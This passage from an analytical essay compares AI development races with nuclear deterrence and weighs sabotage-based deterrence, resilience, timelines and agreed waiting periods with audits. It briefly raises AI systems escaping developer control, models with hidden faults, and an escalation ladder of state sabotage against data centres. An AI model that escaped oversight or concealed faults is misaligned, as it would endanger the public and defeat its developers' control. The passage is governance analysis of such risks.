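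Scharre expanded on this in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, saying that armed forces may automate even if they would prefer not to. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines made faster but worse decisions. A commander who keeps people in charge could lose to one who does not, as a dealer with a slow link loses to a faster firm. Scharre sees the appeal of a speed limit on war but does not know how anyone could impose one.

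The comparison with markets has limits. Share prices recovered within the hour because buyers knew the companies were still worth roughly what they had been that morning. A mistaken attack kills people, which gives the other side a real reason to fight, so a flash war might not stop even if someone could pause it.

War also has physical delays that trading lacks. Scharre expects an exchange of missiles to take several hours and a ground invasion to take days or weeks, however good the software. He thinks fighting too fast for people to manage may be 30 or 40 years away, mainly because armed forces are slow to adopt new methods. It could come sooner if a war forces them to adapt. He expects cyber conflict to reach that point much earlier, and notes that Russian attacks have sometimes disabled Ukrainian systems within seconds.

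### Slack for armed forces

Armed forces can build in slack, as companies do. Scharre gives the example of a war over Taiwan, in which American planners expect China to open with a huge missile attack on airbases in the region, damaging runways before aircraft can take off. If the United States had only a few bases there, its commanders would feel pressure to strike Chinese launchers at the first sign of an attack. With aircraft spread over many airfields, spare fuel, and crews who could repair a runway in hours, they could wait until they knew what had happened. These preparations, like RAND's plans for bombers in the 1950s, need no agreement with the enemy.

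Shooting down the incoming missiles would still have to be automatic. American warships have had an automatic mode since the 1980s for attacks too fast for a crew to handle. Mistakes are much more serious here than on an office network. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft. Even so, a commander can let machines fire at incoming missiles but have people decide whether to attack the bases that launched them, much as RAND separated the evacuation of bombers from the order to attack.

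An armed force could also install circuit breakers in its own weapons. It might program a group of drones to stop and ask for instructions after firing a certain number of shots, losing a certain share of the group or reaching a boundary. An enemy that learned the rule could try to trigger the pause and attack during it. A force with enough reserves to absorb the losses could accept that risk, but a force that expected to lose everything during a pause of a few minutes would probably switch the limit off.

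A pause that binds both sides is harder to arrange because each has to trust the other to stop. An agreed pause in AI development would face the same problem. Such a pause is most realistic before any shooting starts. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea. Rivals could agree on similar rules for drones, such as minimum distances and a signal to withdraw. Neither side would gain much by cheating if both wanted to avoid an accidental war. Once a war had begun, the winning side would have little reason to honour the signal.

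## The race to more capable AI: sabotage, resilience or an agreed wait

A state or company that stops to check whether its AI is safe loses ground to any rival that keeps going. Developers already use AI for much of the research behind the next model, so a small lead might grow faster and faster, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Many researchers think this could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all mental work. Submarines made it safer for nuclear states to wait, but strategists disagree about whether anything could do the same for those who fall behind in AI.

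### When waiting is safe

Riding out a nuclear attack makes sense if four conditions hold:

1. the attack is an event that the victim can recognise;
2. the victim keeps the power to retaliate;
3. that power does not decay while leaders deliberate;
4. the attacker knows all this, and so has little to gain by attacking.

A nuclear explosion is easy to recognise, but a rival's AI research could begin to accelerate out of control without anyone noticing at the time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had extensive access to private data at Anthropic in 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. If outside experts with that much access can't be sure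 months later, a foreign intelligence service will probably do worse. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

A rival's AI breakthrough, unlike a nuclear first strike, does not destroy the other side's means of retaliating. The laggard still has its chips, researchers and models, and a state still has its armed forces. A company that falls behind may lose customers and investors, but it can often copy what the leader did.

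The main difficulty is that a lagging competitor's AI may become less useful against the leader's every week, even if nobody sabotages it, while a missile on a hidden submarine stays just as useful.

Rivals can count missile silos in satellite images, but they have no agreed measure of AI capability, so a would-be attacker could wrongly believe that its lead was decisive. The country that is behind could also misjudge its position. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models can reach superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might notice the danger very late.

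### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a balance called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. A state with sole control of a superintelligence could threaten every other state's survival, and a state that lost control of one could do the same by accident, so rivals would have reason to interfere before it was finished. Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already close to this situation. To keep it stable, they want governments to explain in advance how their sabotage would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

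In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney lists what China might do to an American AI project, from mild to extreme. China could begin with cyberattacks on training runs, then hire criminals to cut cables or damage power connections, assassinate researchers, fire conventional missiles at data centres, and finally use nuclear weapons to strike the data centres or disable electronics across the United States.

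He breaks the argument for MAIM into three claims and gives each a probability: that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70 per cent), that it would then attack seriously enough to delay American AI by at least six months (60 per cent), and that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war (60 per cent). Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three are true. Lowering each probability by ten points gives 15 per cent, and raising each by ten gives 39 per cent. The numbers are one researcher's guesses, but they suggest that a government shouldn't count on sabotage to restrain a rival, or count on avoiding sabotage itself.

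The rule for launching on warning also applies here. Suppose Chinese leaders would consider American dominance as bad as the war that a missile strike on American data centres might start. If waiting a month for better intelligence would certainly make sabotage impossible, they should strike once they are more than 50 per cent sure that American dominance is coming. If there is only a one-in-ten chance of losing the opportunity, the threshold rises to 91 per cent. But if a mistaken covert cyberattack would do only a hundredth as much harm as a mistaken missile strike, the threshold for a cyberattack is 9 per cent, even with the same one-in-ten chance. Mild sabotage based on very weak evidence could therefore become routine.

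### The argument over sabotage

The political scientist Michael Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND doubt that the threat is believable. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before its rivals acted might be able to stop them from acting. They also fear that each side would watch the other so anxiously that a misunderstanding could start a war.

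In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that states will want to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project whether or not anyone has proposed a doctrine, so agreed warnings and inspections are better than an improvised attack. They also say that states should not let a large number of AI systems design the next generation without human involvement.

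David Abecassis, another critic, thinks that kind of research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years, according to most projections. A government can check its intelligence reports if it has years to respond, but with only days it faces much the same pressure as a president with missiles on the way.

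MAIM's proponents deny that the line for provoking an attack has to be precise. American generals have said they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no enemy has tested exactly where that line falls by shutting down the American power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a developer could hand over research to machines gradually. One of the arguments against MAIM that Delaney collects is that the United States might exploit this by advancing in steps too small to provoke an attack.

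Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a different objection. They argue that a state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys, so it may as well keep going and hope the rival doesn't act. Hendrycks and Khoja have a good answer, which is that the threat can apply to the riskiest methods only. A state that gave up fully automated research could carry on with slower, human-supervised research, and would lose much less than if a rival wrecked its data centres.

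Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has been compared to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. Unlike Iran, however, China could respond with nuclear weapons, and a Chinese leader planning to sabotage American AI would have to consider the risk of American nuclear retaliation.

### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium. It has four elements:

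1. **Restraint and reassurance.** The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, and would cooperate against dangers they share, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
2. **Intelligence.** The United States would learn as much as it could about AI progress in China and elsewhere, and would build ways to detect accidents and misuse and to trace attacks to their source.
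3. **Keeping pace.** The United States would invest enough in AI, and in using it, to avoid falling decisively behind.
4. **Resilience.** It would disperse, hide, harden and defend its AI infrastructure and keep spares. More broadly, it would protect power and water systems, improve cybersecurity and prepare the public to cope with disruption.

The plan centres on resilience. Mazarr argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of Cold War deterrence, which depended on neither side being able to disarm the other. He writes that secure retaliation kept the peace and that a constant threat to strike first would have undermined it. This fairly describes what submarines did for both sides, although the United States also spent decades learning to find Soviet ones. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM rests on features of AI, such as huge data centres that are hard to hide, and don't claim that it meets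 the same conditions as nuclear deterrence. Mazarr's point therefore doesn't refute MAIM, but it makes the record of nuclear deterrence poor evidence that MAIM would be stable.

The two plans conflict most directly over hardening. Mazarr wants AI infrastructure that can survive an attack, while Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM should prefer less than the best cybersecurity, so that rivals can monitor AI projects and still use cyberattacks instead of missiles.

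A hidden submarine only preserves its owner's ability to retaliate, but a hardened data centre goes on training more capable models, so a rival might see the hardening as preparation for a breakout. A government could reduce this problem by concentrating on what it needs to recover, such as offline copies of its models, spare power equipment and hospitals that can work without a network, and leaving its largest training sites exposed. Similarly, the Polaris missiles of the 1960s were well protected but too inaccurate to disarm the Soviet Union.

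Resilience also protects a country better against sabotage than against being overtaken. A country that can rebuild its data centres need not retaliate against a suspected attacker within hours, but it may still fall behind a rival that was not attacked. Mazarr advises keeping pace to prevent this, but if both countries do so, the race continues.

### Is progress gradual enough?

Mazarr's plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields and probably over a longer period than its advocates expect. In that case, no country would gain absolute power in a single moment, and a country that fell behind would have time to respond.

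The strongest evidence against the longer period comes from inside a leading developer. METR worked for 11 weeks on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

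The estimate is uncertain. Different analyses of the tests put it between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old pace, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, sharply shortened their forecasts in response to the assessment. They now all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows it down. But such forecasts depend heavily on assumptions about research judgment. In *AI Takeoff*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ronbodkin (2026) modifies their model so that AI is slower to learn which experimental results will prove valuable outside the laboratory. This change alone delays the arrival of AI that outperforms top experts by 20 months, from June 2027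 to February 2029.

The better part of Mazarr's case, which he could make whichever of these dates he accepted, is that better AI takes years to turn into power because people have to test discoveries and factories have to make things. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who expect very capable AI soon, but aren't especially worried about it, are assuming such a long delay. She suggests measuring how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, would fit into each calendar year once AI had automated scientists' intellectual work. Suppose a missile defence would have taken 20 years to develop at the old pace. A rival would have ten years to respond if progress were twice as fast, and two years if it were ten times as fast.

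The evidence from 2026 therefore supports Mazarr's view that there may be no single threshold, but makes his longer period look doubtful for AI research itself. It doesn't settle how quickly a lead would change the military balance. Governments that follow his plan need to be ready to respond within a few years, possibly less.

### What a wait costs

The effect of waiting on a race is easy to illustrate. Suppose two developers start level and each doubles its capability every T days. If one stops for w days, the other ends up ahead by a factor of:

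2^(w/T)

| Capability doubles every | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.03 | 1.12 | 1.19 |
| 6 months | 1.05 | 1.26 | 1.41 |
| 3 months | 1.11 | 1.58 | 1.98 |

A side that waits 90 days falls behind by a factor of about 1.4 if capability doubles every six months, and about 1.2 if it doubles every twelve.

If both developers then progress at the same constant rate, the gap stays the same, but it widens if more capable AI speeds up research. Two developers on the same path, 90 days apart, differ in capability by a factor of 1.4 while capability doubles every six months, and by a factor of 2 once it doubles every three months. By contrast, a president who rides out an all-out Russian attack on the 400 American silo missiles takes a one-time loss of about 300, since about 100 would survive by the earlier estimate. Waiting another week would not increase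 the danger to the submarines if they stayed hidden.

The formula treats capability as a single quantity, which it isn't. A factor of 1.4 might make no difference in selling office software but a large difference in breaking into a military network. The formula also leaves out what a trailing developer can copy or steal, and what a developer gains by using the wait to find faults in its model. Most importantly, it assumes that the developer that waits stops completely, whereas the main current proposal would restrict only the newest model.

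### Nuclear weapons as a limit on the leader

States with secure nuclear forces already have some protection against a rival that gets far ahead in AI. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made this case in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, Winter-Levy said, yet the United States can't force Russia to give up anything it considers vital, because Russia could raise the risk of nuclear war in response. A country with far better AI would face the same limit as long as its rivals could retaliate.

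A nuclear arsenal meets the four conditions much better than a lagging AI programme. An invasion or an ultimatum is easy to recognise, the weapons don't become weaker just because someone else trains a better model, and everyone knows they exist. To remove the limit, the leader would have to find and destroy nearly all of them, cut them off from their commanders or shoot down those that survived. A strike that destroyed 95 per cent of China's roughly 620 warheads would leave about 31. The attacker could not rehearse the strike against the real target, so its president would be risking whole cities on an untested system.

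Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, conclude that the winner of the AI race will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people.) They also show that deterrence has large limits. An American president could credibly threaten nuclear war over an invasion of the United States, but probably not over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A country with much better AI might therefore win a series of wars over places that its nuclear-armed rivals would not risk destruction to defend.

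Few countries and no companies have nuclear weapons. A nuclear threat also cannot deter an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. At most, the threat could make the developer's government more careful beforehand.

Some people think even a large arsenal would protect a state only for a time. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence might invent ways to overcome nuclear deterrence. Winter-Levy thinks this depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than other states adapt. If it does, their forces become vulnerable for a while. He thinks the danger is greater when rivals can't see an advance. They would notice a huge new missile defence under construction, but not software that had suddenly become better at analysing existing satellite images.

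Both he and Lalwani expect states to respond, often with cheap measures such as decoys, netting over roads and faster launchers. These responses make a successful disarming strike unlikely in the near future. But a government that believes its arsenal will stop working in five years may still prefer to act while the arsenal works.

Better AI could make nuclear forces less safe even if it never made them useless. Goldstein and Salib suggest that states fearing an AI-assisted strike on their leadership could spread launch authority more widely or build systems that fire unless someone sends a coded message at regular intervals. Survivable forces were supposed to make this kind of automation unnecessary. Such systems would be more dangerous than the Soviet Perimeter, because a broken radio link alone could set them off. Goldstein and Salib also imagine a weaker state threatening to detonate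 a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent.

### Proposals to wait together

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help make slowing down possible (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later had 1,171 signatures, including those of chief scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The signatories warned that automated research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked for an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, which they said the world lacked, but not for a slowdown to begin immediately.

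In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the signatories, made a more specific proposal. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer.

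Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), it has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

A waiting period delays progress less than one might expect, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both delays are longer than a single wait because the wait applies to each new model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone full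 automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The two estimates roughly agree, but this is weak confirmation because both use the same group's model of AI progress.

In an earlier essay, Amodei hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two, and these estimates fall well short of that. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day version to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the driver should stop. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown, because he believes safety will take many years and the American lead over China is much shorter.

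Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thinks companies can build it safely. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that even his milder proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

The critics are right that the wait would gain little time overall. It would still give people a fixed period to examine each model before that model helped to build its successor, which is useful if the model has a hidden fault. Because the delay is small, a company might accept the rule without knowing whether its foreign rivals will follow. A wait long enough to gain years would require a far greater sacrifice, and probably no company or country would accept it unless its main rivals did too.

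### Checking that everyone waits

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, another LessWrong post, suggests a way to enforce such a rule. During training, a developer saves successive versions of a model. It would send an auditor a hash of each version it might want to use, meaning a short code computed from the model's exact contents. For a set number of days after that, staff could use the version only for safety testing. The period might begin at 10 days and grow to 90, since some faults in more capable models take longer to appear. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for example to stop a harmful model that was already causing damage.

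The hash would prevent a company from swapping in a different model later, but it wouldn't show what staff had done with the model in the meantime. To catch an unregistered version, an auditor would need records of how the company used its computers, and probably evaluators on site. The auditor would also have to decide which models were capable enough for the rule to apply, and the disagreement over Anthropic's July models suggests this would be difficult.

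The problem is much harder between countries. A government can penalise its own companies, as an exchange can halt its own market, but no authority governs both the United States and China. Hendrycks and Khoja mention devices that confirm where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. They think the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept such checks, but it might also give them a reason to hide what they are doing. Anthropic withheld evidence even from evaluators it had invited, and a government would surely show less to a foreign inspector.

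Dispersing and concealing AI infrastructure, as Mazarr recommends, would make inspection harder still, much as hiding the MX missiles conflicted with arms control.

Longer waits require more reliable inspections. Gould and Bostock estimate that a developer that secretly ignored a 60-day rule would reach superintelligence about four months before one that obeyed it. A developer that secretly ignored a two-year pause could gain two years. Rivals might therefore accept short waits with imperfect inspections, but they would want far better inspections before agreeing to a long pause.
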